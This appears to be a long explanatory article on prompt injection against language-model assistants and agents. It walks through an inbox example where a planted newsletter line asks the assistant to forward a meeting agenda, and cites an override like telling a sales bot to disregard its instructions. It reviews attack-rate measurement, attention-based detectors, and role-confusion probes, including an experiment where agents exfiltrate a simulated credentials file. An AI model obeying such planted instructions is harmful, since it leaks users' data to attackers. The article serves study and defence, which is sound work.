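# Prompt injection: how injected instructions gain weight in the context window and pass keyword filters

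## What prompt injection is and how outside text reaches a model

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The attacker places an instruction in text the model will read, such as a page to translate or an email to sort. The model then follows the instruction, although the people who run and use the software supplied the text only as material to work on. In early chat programs, the result was mostly embarrassment. Many models now work as agents that use tools to do things like read web pages, send email or run code, and an agent that follows an attacker's instruction can do real damage.

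In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation task if the sentence it had to translate was an instruction to do something else. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. The phrase had appeared on Twitter in May, but Willison's post spread it. That same week, a recruitment firm released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and people soon got it to recite its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

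In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, published in November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro studied how an attacker could make GPT-3 reveal the developer's instructions, which they called prompt leaking, or swap its task for the attacker's, which they called goal hijacking. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for either. In these cases the attacker typed to the model directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could instead plant the instruction in material that a model would later fetch for someone else. Their targets included Bing's chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4.

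### Tokens, role tags and tools

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model uses the whole sequence to compute the next token, adds that token to the sequence, and repeats until the output is complete. The context window is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output, whatever its source. The essay *"Disregard that!" attacks* explains that in a coding assistant this includes the code, the style guide and perhaps some documentation that the model has looked up. The user typed only a small part of this text and may never have seen the rest.

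Applications therefore label each part of the text with a role tag, which shows whether it comes from the developer (system), the user, the model or a tool. The application sets the tags, and the model cannot change them. However, the tags reach the model as tokens in the same sequence as everything else. The model can use them as evidence in its calculation, but no separate mechanism prevents text under one tag from having the same effect as text under another.

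OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, describes how models use tools. A system or developer message lists the available tools and how to call them. To use one, the model writes a message addressed to that tool. The application runs the tool, appends the response to the conversation under the tool tag, and invokes the model again on the longer conversation. This repeats until the model ends its turn. Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the context window and can affect every token the model writes afterwards.

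### An inbox with an instruction in it

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's unread email. There are three messages. A colleague has sent the agenda for the next meeting, a courier has announced a parcel, and a garden shop that the user has never dealt with has sent a newsletter. In the newsletter's last paragraph the sender tells any AI assistant reading it to forward the meeting agenda to an address at the shop. That sentence is an injected instruction: an instruction planted by an attacker in text that the model reads. The texts enter the context in this order:

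| Step | What enters the context | Who wrote it | Role tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules for the assistant and descriptions of its mail tools | The developer | System |
| 2 | The request for a summary | The user | User |
| 3 | A call to the tool that reads mail | The model | Model |
| 4 | All three emails, with the injected instruction in the last | The colleague, the courier and the shop | Tool |
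| 5 | Either the summary or a call to the tool that forwards mail | The model | Model |

The tag at step 4 records which channel the text came through but not who wrote it. Three people who do not know each other wrote the text, one of them with bad intentions, and all of it arrives as the output of a mail program that worked correctly. Nobody has stolen a password or broken into anything. The outcome depends on what the model writes at step 5. If it writes a call to the forwarding tool, the application sends the agenda, adds a confirmation to the context and runs the model again. The model may then write a good summary, which may or may not mention that it sent the agenda.

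Anthropic's assistant Claude can send, reply to and forward Gmail messages, and will do so without asking first if the user allows it, according to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes a campaign that the security firm Barracuda analysed in October 2026. A single message carried both a conventional lure for the human recipient and a hidden instruction for the assistant that summarises the inbox, meant to make it present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

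### The intended ranking

Developers intend some of this text to carry more authority than the rest. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its own fixed rules first, followed by system messages (which come from OpenAI), developer messages, user messages, and default guidelines that context can override. Tool output, quoted text, attachments and the model's own earlier messages come last and have no authority. Elsewhere, "system" often includes the developer's text, which shortens the ranking to system, user, then tool output.

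By default, an instruction inside a tool's output is information about what somebody wrote. A model that followed the ranking could tell the user about the newsletter's odd request or leave it out of the summary, but it would not forward the agenda.

Users can make a large exception to this default by giving outside text authority. Had the user written "and do whatever my colleague asks", an instruction in the colleague's email would count, but the one in the newsletter still would not. Programmers constantly do this without saying so when they expect a coding assistant to follow the directions in a project's README file. OpenAI wants its models to follow such instructions when they are clearly intended and low in risk, to ignore those that are clearly unrelated to the task, and to ask when an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects. In one of its examples, a user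 tells the assistant to carry out the steps on a company wiki page that an attacker has altered. The assistant should stop and ask when it finds directions there to disable two-factor authentication.

This is sensible, but it means the model can't follow a rule like "never obey a tool". It has to judge what the user would have wanted, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the ranking was fundamentally unchanged, but that manipulation by third parties was now listed as a separate source of risk. The document describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and OpenAI warns that they do not yet fully do so, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Research that Willison summarised in June 2026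 suggests that models rely more on a text's style than on its tag.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. OpenAI gives the example of a customer who tells a car dealer's sales bot to disregard its instructions and sell a car for one dollar. In this case, the developer stands to lose. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction arrives in outside content, such as a web page or email. The attacker may have no access to the application, and the victim is usually the user, who has done nothing unusual. The essay *"Disregard that!" attacks* argues that keeping untrustworthy people away from the keyboard does not help, because the danger lies in untrusted material of any kind.

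Greshake and colleagues classified the routes by how the text reaches the model. An attacker can plant it on a page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or email it to the victim. A person can also copy a passage from the attacker's site and paste it into a chat without reading it closely. Pasted text doesn't fit neatly into either definition, because it arrives under the user tag but the user did not write it and would not endorse it. The user's own words carry the same tag, so even a model that reads role tags perfectly has to guess where the passage begins and ends. OpenAI asks its models to make that guess and to treat the passage as quoted text.

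### Jailbreaking, SQL injection and false information

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own rules, for instance by giving out information its maker has told it to withhold. According to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a jailbreak disguises a malicious request as a benign one, while an injection disguises user input as a system-level instruction. This distinction fits the attacks of 2022 better than it fits the inbox example, where the shop doesn't need to impersonate the developer or anyone else.

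A better test is whether the request would be acceptable from the right person. Most jailbreaks fail it, because a request for help with a weapon is objectionable whoever makes it. The newsletter's instruction to forward an agenda passes, because a user could reasonably ask an assistant to do that. The only problem is who gave the instruction. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does little against such injections. An attacker can combine jailbreaking with prompt injection, and writers have not always distinguished the terms. Greshake and colleagues, for example, also used "prompt injection" for users getting around a model's content restrictions.

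The comparison with SQL injection explains why prompt injection has remained a problem. SQL is a language for querying databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting whatever a customer typed as a name into a command. If that text contains the right punctuation, the database runs the end of it as a second command, which may delete a table. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately, so the database treats the name as a value, whatever characters it contains.

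In 2022, Willison hoped for the same arrangement in language models, with one field for instructions and others for data. One of OpenAI's models already accepted an instruction and an input separately, but injections in the input still worked. Four days after his first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought the parameterised remedy was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. An application can keep instructions and data in separate fields, but both end up in one sequence of tokens, and the model has no parser to tell them apart.

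The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took the same view in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the centre's David C warned that current models enforce no security boundary inside a prompt and that treating prompt injection like SQL injection can undermine defences. The centre thinks the flaw may never be fully fixed. It advises concentrating on reducing the impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

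Outside text can also mislead a model without giving it an instruction. If the courier's email gives the wrong delivery date, the summary will probably repeat it, and a person reading the inbox would make the same mistake. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, make this distinction for investigators who use language models to examine seized devices. A suspect can falsify information in the evidence, which may fool any reader, or embed an instruction in it, which only the model will follow.

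The difference matters for defence because a detector that looks for instructions will miss a false statement. False statements do not always work for the attacker, though. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Thornton (2026), who added comments to program code claiming that somebody had already audited it. The comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models.

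Some text can be read as either advice or an instruction. In another of OpenAI's examples, a web page recommends that people check their eligibility for a tax credit by opening a link that contains their social security number. A human would read this as bad advice, but a model that opens the link for the user leaks the number, and OpenAI counts that as following an embedded instruction.

### What an attack success rate measures

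Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the injected instruction asks. If the assistant forwards the agenda in 12 runs out of 100, the rate is 12%. Researchers must decide whether forwarding means that the model called the tool or that the email was actually sent. They must also decide whether to count a run in which the assistant sends the agenda and then warns the user. Breitinger and colleagues count an error they induced as a success unless the model gives a warning specific enough to point the examiner to it. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the definition of success varies between studies.

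An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker who makes k attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% success rate per attempt becomes 63% over a hundred attempts. Two tests of the same model can therefore produce very different figures if one measures the share of attempts that succeed and the other measures the share of targets compromised at least once. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons of unlike things. Their main examples are jailbreaks, but the argument also applies to prompt injection.

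Two results from August 2026, both of which Willison discusses, show how far apart the figures can be. Anthropic commissioned a test of auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code in which a classifier decides whether actions may go ahead. The testers used 72 scenarios of indirect injection, and none of their 720 attempts succeeded. Less than three weeks later the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that, he says, works 80% of the time. (A reader objected that this was not prompt injection in the strict sense, since the model followed no planted instruction, and Willison agreed.)

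Both figures can be right. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a warning that small evaluations leave wide margins of error. After zero successes in n independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence, which is 0.4% for 720 attempts. If attempts within one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the effective n is closer to 72 and the limit closer to 4%. Either limit holds only for attacks like those in the test, and Rehberger was free to look for other kinds.

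An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence. An attack success rate measured without adaptive attacks may be a poor guide to how well a defence would stop a determined attacker. Breitinger and colleagues describe a defence that marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the developer's instructions. It cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%, but its inventors conceded that an attacker who knows a fixed marking can imitate it. Attackers may find it easy to learn the marking. Breitinger and colleagues point out that a commercial product ships with the same prompts for every customer, so an attacker can study a copy in private before attacking the real target.

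## What it means for an instruction to carry weight

If the assistant in the inbox example forwards the agenda, it is natural to say that the newsletter's sentence carried more weight than the user's request. That can mean three things. Attention share is the fraction of a model's attention, at a given step, that falls on a given stretch of text. Causal influence is how much the output changes when someone removes or alters that text. Priority is which of two conflicting instructions the model obeys. (A network's "weights", its trained parameters, are a separate matter.)

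Attention, influence and priority can differ a great deal, but people often treat them as the same thing, typically by measuring attention and then drawing conclusions about obedience. When a model summarizes a colleague's email, the agenda in that email has a large influence on the summary but contains no instruction, so the question of priority does not arise. A legal notice at the foot of the same email may attract some attention without changing the summary.

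### Attention share

Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, carries information from one token to another. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At the current position, a head computes a query, a list of numbers that represents what information would be useful there. For every token so far it computes a key, to compare with the query, and a value, which holds the information it can pass on. The head scores token i by how well its key matches the query:

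s_i = (q · k_i) / √d

Here q is the query, k_i is the key of token i, and d is the number of entries in each. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The head then outputs the average of the values, weighted by those shares: Σ_i a_i v_i.

Suppose the context holds only two tokens, a user's instruction that scores 2 and a filler token that scores 0. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the instruction gets 7.39/8.39 of the attention, or 88%, and the filler gets 12%. An attacker then adds a token that scores 3. Its exponential is about 20.09, which brings the total to 28.48. The injected token gets 71% of the attention, and the instruction's share falls to 26%.

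The instruction's score is still 2, and it still gets 7.4 times as much attention as each filler token. Its share fell only because the shares must add up to one. Harmless text can also reduce its share. With a hundred filler tokens and no attacker, the instruction would get 7% of the attention.

This simplification leaves out most of a real model. Even the small model Qwen2-1.5B has 336 attention heads, each with its own shares, so anyone reporting a single figure must choose which heads to include and how to average them. Instructions also span many tokens, and a long passage can receive a large total share even when each token's share is small.

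The example also leaves out the values. Suppose the injected token's value pushes the output towards forwarding the agenda with a strength of 0.1, while the instruction's value pushes it towards writing the summary with a strength of 1. Multiplying each strength by its share of attention gives 0.07 and 0.26, so the instruction has the larger effect with about a third of the attention that the injected token gets. Attention is harder to interpret after the first layer, because each position already holds a mixture of information from earlier tokens. A later head that attends to a full stop may be picking up information from the sentence before it.

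Still, attention is the only route by which a token can affect the computation at later positions. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, studied ways of adapting a model to a task by adding material to its context. When they blocked attention to the added material, performance returned to its earlier level. A passage that gets no attention therefore has no influence, but we can't infer from this how much influence a given share of attention produces.

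### Causal influence

The most direct way to find out whether a text mattered is to take it out and run the model again. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define influence this way: tokens influence a model if removing them would substantially affect what it generates. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, apply the idea to agents with a leave-one-out score:

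Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

C is the context, Y is an action the agent proposes, and X is a stretch of text such as the user's request or the output of one tool. The score is high if Y is much less likely without X.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the inbox assistant has a 60% probability of calling the forwarding tool. Removing the newsletter lowers the probability to 1%, so the newsletter's score is log(60/1), or about 4.1. Removing the user's request lowers it only to 50%, so the request's score is log(60/50), or about 0.2. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injected instructions in the data that agents retrieve with their tools. In successful attacks, the user's request lost most of its influence on the harmful action, while one piece of outside text gained a lot of influence.

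The method can miss an injected instruction that appears in two emails, because removing either copy may change little while the other remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead repeatedly remove random subsets of the text, which can expose such duplicates but takes many more runs. Kim and colleagues save time by computing the scores on a smaller model, which they assume responds to removals much as the agent's own model would.

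However, a high score for outside text does not prove an attack. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't supply her account number. The agent has to look up the number with a banking tool, so the tool's output has to influence the transfer, even though the user chose the recipient and authorised the payment.

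Ahad and colleagues constructed 24 cases of this kind and rebuilt Kim and colleagues' score from its published description. In every case, under both scoring models, moving the required detail from the user's message to a legitimate tool result made the same authorised action look more like an attack. The average shift was 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. An unauthorised action, such as paying someone other than Alice, shifted the score further in the same direction, but only by another 0.53 and 0.46. A threshold lenient enough to let every authorised action through caught 12 of 48 unauthorised ones with Llama's scores and 18 of 48 with Gemma's.

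These cases were constructed, but the pattern also appeared in ordinary benchmark tasks. The user's text was the dominant influence in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the necessary detail, compared with 17% where the agent had to look it up. The sample was small, at 29 decisions.

*AttriGuard* (2026) describes another defence, which is meant to allow for such dependence. It counts a tool call as driven by outside text only if the call depends on that text more than the user's task warrants. This definition is better, but a removal test can measure only the dependence, and someone still has to decide how much the task warrants.

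### Priority

Measuring an instruction's priority requires a conflict with another instruction. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes tests of instruction following, which check whether a model satisfies an instruction, from tests of instruction hierarchy, which show which instruction the model follows when sources of different rank give conflicting instructions.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models on 41 pairs of instructions that no answer can satisfy together, such as "respond in JSON" and "respond in plain prose". A program checks which instruction the answer follows. When there was no conflict, each model obeyed the instructions at least 94% of the time. When the system message contained one instruction and the user's message contained its opposite, the share of answers that followed the system message ranged from 10% to 96% across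 models.

Those percentages do not isolate the effect of the role tags, because a model may follow prose more readily than JSON or favour whichever instruction comes later. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore swapped the two instructions and ran a control with both in the user's message. Compared with that control, putting an instruction in the system message raised obedience to it by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B but lowered it by 29 points in Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind the 10% figure. It made almost no difference in Gemma-3-27B, whose input format has no separate system role and places the developer's text in the user's turn.

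So models differ in whether they give the system message priority over the user, at least on the format and style conflicts that the benchmark covers. The study doesn't show whether the same is true of conflicts over safety.

The attack success rate is an imperfect measure of priority, because an assistant can follow an injected instruction and still do what the user asked. It can forward the agenda, as the newsletter requests, and also write the user's summary. Doing both breaks the intended ranking, but the assistant hasn't chosen the newsletter over the user. It would have to choose if the injected instruction told it to write something else instead of the summary.

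### The distraction effect

In an influential 2024 paper, *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues tried to explain prompt injection through attention. For each head, they added up the attention to the original instruction from the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the first token of its answer. In Llama-3-8B, some heads put much of their attention on the original instruction when the accompanying data was harmless, but shifted it to the injected instruction when the data contained one. They named this shift the distraction effect and built a detector based on it.

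The researchers first looked for the heads that show the effect. GPT-4 wrote 30 random sentences, and they made a second version of each with a simple injected instruction added. They ran both sets and compared each head's average attention to the original instruction. They kept a head only if its average on the harmless set, minus four standard deviations, was above its average on the attack set plus four standard deviations. In Llama-3-8B, about 0.3% of heads passed, or three out of 1,024.

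The detector's focus score is the average share of attention that the kept heads give to the original instruction. If the score falls below a threshold, the detector reports an injection. The detector needs no extra run of the model, because the model already computes its attention. However, it does need access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models rarely give to outsiders.

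Hung and colleagues evaluated the detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across five small models, the detector scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on two collections of attacks. On one collection, its score with Llama-3-8B was 0.99 using the chosen heads but only 0.82 using all of them. The focus score fell only slightly as the data grew longer, so the dilution in the hundred-token example does not directly apply to the chosen heads.

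Most of these inputs were short, whereas an agent may read pages of structured tool output. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (October 2026), Kawasaki and Lee tested the method on agent benchmarks and proposed a revision, AttnDA. They also fixed a bug in the original code that could add the start-of-input token twice and so misplace the boundaries between instruction and data.

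AttnDA uses every head. It gives a head more weight if its focus on the instruction differs clearly and consistently between attacks and harmless inputs, whether that focus is higher or lower during attacks. The table gives the average AUROC over the same five models, first with heads or weights learned from the synthetic sentences, then with training on examples from the benchmark itself.

| Test set | Attention Tracker, synthetic training | AttnDA, synthetic training | Attention Tracker, matching training | AttnDA, matching training |
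|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short single inputs) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails to a simulated assistant) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (agents with tools) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (agents with tools, multi-step tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, the original method does little better than guessing, even with heads selected using AgentDojo examples. Kawasaki and Lee investigated why in Qwen2-1.5B. On the short inputs, nearly all the useful heads attended less to the user's instruction during an attack, as expected from the distraction effect, but on AgentDojo 42% of heads attended more to it. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards such heads, while AttnDA can use them.

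The exact percentages may change, because the AgentDojo sample contained only 51 cases and about a quarter of the heads did not reliably keep the same direction when Kawasaki and Lee resampled the training data. AttnDA also needs training examples from the setting where it is used. It scored no more than 0.65 on AgentDojo when trained on any of the other three benchmarks. An injected instruction does seem to change a model's attention, but the change differs between settings and isn't always a loss of attention to the user.

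### Whether attention explains obedience

The claim that models follow whatever gets the most attention has some support. Among the types of attack that Hung and colleagues compared, the more successful ones drew more attention away from the original instruction. The detection results don't test the claim, because they show whether a detector can identify an injected instruction, and a model may process such an instruction without following it.

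Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested a closely related question, whether attention predicts the effect of removing part of the text, though they did not test it on attacks. A simple average of attention over all heads worked well for some models and badly for others. In one example, a model used a report of a football match to answer a question about a player's shortest field goal. One head attended strongly to the three distances that the answer mentioned, but the average over all heads was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

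They then trained a method to give each head its own coefficient, using 2,000 examples with 32 random removals per example. On new texts, it predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that perform dozens of removals for each text. So attention contains information about causal influence, but one has to learn which heads carry it.

Li, Filippov and colleagues (June 2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, studied attacks on language models that grade students' work. In these attacks, a student adds text to an answer to get a better mark. They tested three types of attack on five models, using 30 questions with 100 real answers to each. On average, the mark rose in 56.9% of attempts, counting any rise, however small.

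They also measured attention in one of the models, Qwen3-4B, averaged over all layers and heads, and compared three defensive instructions that a teacher might add to the prompt. An instruction to treat the student's answer purely as data, placed before the answer, drew 0.073 of the attention and cut attention on the injected text by 54.5%. A reminder after the answer to use only the official marking scheme drew more attention, about 0.090, but cut attention on the injected text by only 32%. A list of manipulations to disregard, also after the answer, drew 0.071 and cut attention on the injected text by 28%.

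Li and colleagues attribute the notice's advantage to its placement and framing. This is plausible because the model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. A notice placed before the injected text can therefore change how the model processes that text, while a later reminder can affect only the processing that follows it. But the three defences differed in both wording and position, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of each.

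The result is evidence against the idea that instructions simply compete for attention and that a defensive one works by drawing as much as possible. It is weaker evidence about whether the model obeys the injected text, because Li and colleagues judged these three defences by how much attention remained on that text, not by the marks the model gave. They also averaged attention over all heads, a measure that proved unreliable in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests.

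Like attention, other internal signals can predict what a model does without controlling it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal state whether a command was an instruction to carry out or material to work on. On Qwen-2.5-7B it reached an AUROC of 0.92 in the strictest test. The researchers then replaced the part of the internal state that separates instructions from material with the same part from a different prompt. This never changed which tool the model chose when done at layers 8 to 16, but at layers 18 to 22 it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of trials. The distinction was readable at earlier layers than those where changing it had much effect on the decision.

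Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier could predict from the model's internal state, with 97% accuracy, whether the model would follow the system's or the user's instruction. They then tried to make the model follow the system message on four of their conflicts by shifting its internal state in various directions. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance with the system message from 13% to only 16%. Another direction, which averaged the results for the four individual conflicts, raised it to 53%.

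On this evidence, attention share can help detect an injection, but it poorly explains why a model obeys one. To explain that, researchers have to intervene on the supposed cause and show that the model's behaviour changes.

### Matching claims to measurements

Many everyday statements about weight become testable once it is clear which sense they need.

| Claim | Sense it needs | A suitable test |
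|---|---|---|
| The injected text captured the model's focus | Attention share | Compare shares in specified heads with and without the injected text |
| The email made the agent send the file | Causal influence | Remove the email and run the agent again |
| A long document drowned out the user's request | Causal influence | Lengthen the document and measure how much removing the request still changes the output |
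| The injection overrode the developer's rule | Priority | Make the two conflict, then swap their contents and role tags |

Text can also strongly influence a model without giving any instruction. The strongest of the three attacks on the grading models added 32 invented examples of graded answers, all with full marks. These examples contained no instruction to obey, so a test of priority would miss the attack, but a removal test could detect it.

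Some claims involve none of the three senses. OpenAI's Model Spec gives tool output no authority. This is a rule about what a model should obey, so measuring a model's behaviour could not prove it wrong. The difference between influence and authority matters in practice. In the example of the money sent to Alice, the banking tool's output has a large influence on the payment but no authority over it, and the payment is still exactly what the user asked for.

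A defence can use attention to find and remove injected text even if we don't know what causes a model to obey that text. It only needs attention to show reliably where the text is.

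## How models judge who is speaking

The garden shop's instruction reaches the inbox assistant under a tool tag. Tool output has no authority in the intended ranking, but the assistant may obey the instruction anyway. To explain why, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that a language model infers the source of a text mainly from how the text sounds, and much less from its role tag. Users write requests, so a request in an email resembles user text, and the model gives it the authority meant for the user. The paper calls this role confusion.

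If they are right, developers are relying on a label that models barely use. The claim is about what happens inside a model, so nobody can settle it by looking at outputs alone.

### Role probes

For every token, each layer of a model produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that later layers build on. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from these numbers. Ye and colleagues wanted a probe to predict a token's role.

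In ordinary conversations, text under the user tag also sounds like a user, so it would be unclear whether a probe trained on them had learned the tag or the style. To avoid this, the researchers made five copies of each of 250 passages of non-conversational web text. They wrapped the copies in the tags for system text, user text, the model's private reasoning, its answers and tool output. The words were the same in all five copies, so only the effect of the tag could distinguish them. The researchers also used filler text to keep the positions comparable.

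They ran the model on all 1,250 copies and recorded the hidden state of every token in the passages, leaving out the tags themselves. They then fitted a multinomial logistic regression, which turns a hidden state h into a probability for each role r:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

Training sets the vector w_r and the number b_r for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles. A token's Userness is the probability the probe assigns to the user role, and its Toolness is the probability for the tool role. The probabilities add up to one, so a token can't score high on both. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer and mostly reported results from the middle layer.

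The researchers tested the probe for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a conversation about growing tomatoes. The user's messages averaged 74% Userness with the tags in place and 75% after the researchers deleted all the tags. Since the probe had learned only how tags affect hidden states, this suggests that a user's writing style affects those states in much the same way.

In a test closer to prompt injection, the researchers took 200 conversations from public collections and put each one inside tool tags, as if an agent had fetched it. The table gives the average scores for the users' messages.

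| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness under tool tags stayed between 76% and 88%, and changing the tag lowered it by only 3 to 12 percentage points. It would be close to zero if the hidden states followed the tags.

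Ye and colleagues conclude that a model has a single internal feature for each role, which both the tag and the style activate. The scores don't quite establish this, because a probe measures hidden states along a few fixed directions, and two separate features can both register along the same direction, as the researchers acknowledge in a note. The hidden states must also keep some trace of the tag, or no probe could have learned to tell the five copies apart. On real messages the style affects the score much more than the tag does, but the model may still have other information about the source that the probe doesn't pick up.

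### One command in 212 framings

Userness matters for security only if models are more likely to obey text with higher userness. Ye and colleagues tested this on an agent running gpt-oss-20b that could access a command line and a folder containing a hidden file of simulated credentials. The user asked the agent for a short summary of a web page, which was one of ten Wikipedia articles into which the researchers had inserted an instruction to send the file to an outside site.

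The researchers kept the wording of this instruction fixed and varied only the text around it, using 212 framings. Of these, 73 stated in plain words where the text came from, 42 borrowed message formats from other models, 67 were small variations on such formats, and 30 were controls that gave no source. The researchers ran 1,000 attempts, each with a randomly drawn framing and page, and counted an attempt as successful if the agent sent the file.

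For each attempt, they averaged Userness over the tokens of the instruction, leaving out the framing and the rest of the page. Framings that attributed the instruction to the user made up 24% of the total, but every framing in the top 5% by Userness was of this kind. Attack success rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% in the lowest-scoring group of attempts to 70% in the highest. The score depends only on the input, so it is available before the model writes anything.

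The researchers predicted attack success from Userness and the declared role together, because framings that name the user might simply be better attacks that also happen to raise Userness. With the declared role held constant, each additional 10 percentage points of Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, which would turn a 10% chance into about 17%.

So Userness carries information that the declared role does not, but the result is still a correlation. Two framings that name the same role can differ in ways that affect both the score and the outcome. A causal test would shift the model's hidden states towards the user role without changing the text. Informal follow-up experiments have begun to do this, and at least one found that the shift made attacks succeed more often.

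In a longer June 2026 account of the work, Ye and colleagues also discuss an attack that imitates a model's own reasoning. The attack worked on every model they tested in late 2025, but the leading closed models now mostly resist it.

### How far to trust the probes

Ye and colleagues probed only four open models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and ran the experiment with 212 framings on just one of them. Outsiders can't probe closed models. The method also requires roles that a linear classifier can separate. Ye and colleagues report that every model they tested separated user text from the model's answers well, but that fewer separated reasoning well. Most of their results come from gpt-oss-20b, which separated all the roles unusually well.

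Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probe to two more open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. They scored how much the outside text registered as system text rather than user text, and compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless inputs. The score separated successful attacks from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma. It separated failed attacks less well, at 0.63 and 0.76. Attention Tracker, the detector based on the distraction effect, did better than the probe on successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89.

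This supports a link between role confusion and obedience. However, to get enough successes, Gupta and Tembey had replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that presented the planted instruction as authoritative, and that wording alone could raise a system-text score. These versions made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. Since Qwen showed the larger gap between successes and failures, the added wording can't explain the whole pattern.

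A probe can also score highly by detecting something trivial. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined a probe meant to detect injections in an agent that operates a computer. It told injected steps from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. Between real injections and scrambled controls it scored 0.489, about the same as guessing, so it was not responding to what the instructions meant. Ye and colleagues' training method guards against such shortcuts by showing every passage under every tag. It can't guarantee that their probe behaves as intended on real conversations, which differ from its training text in many ways.

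### Recognising attacks or recognising roles

One of Ye and colleagues' own results seems to count against their theory. In a similar agent task, a standard injection succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b but only 0–2% of the time against the other models, including gpt-oss-120b. Yet user-style text under tool tags had almost the same Userness in the hidden states of both gpt-oss models. If role confusion were enough for an attack to succeed, the injection should have worked much more often against gpt-oss-120b.

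The researchers reply that such models resist because they recognise the attack. A model could ignore the garden shop's instruction because it registers that the text came from a tool and so has no authority. Ye and colleagues call this role perception, and it would work whatever the wording. The model could also ignore the instruction because requests to send private files to strangers resemble attacks in its training data, but this protects it only against attacks that look familiar. The researchers take this distinction from *The Illusion of Role Separation* by Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025).

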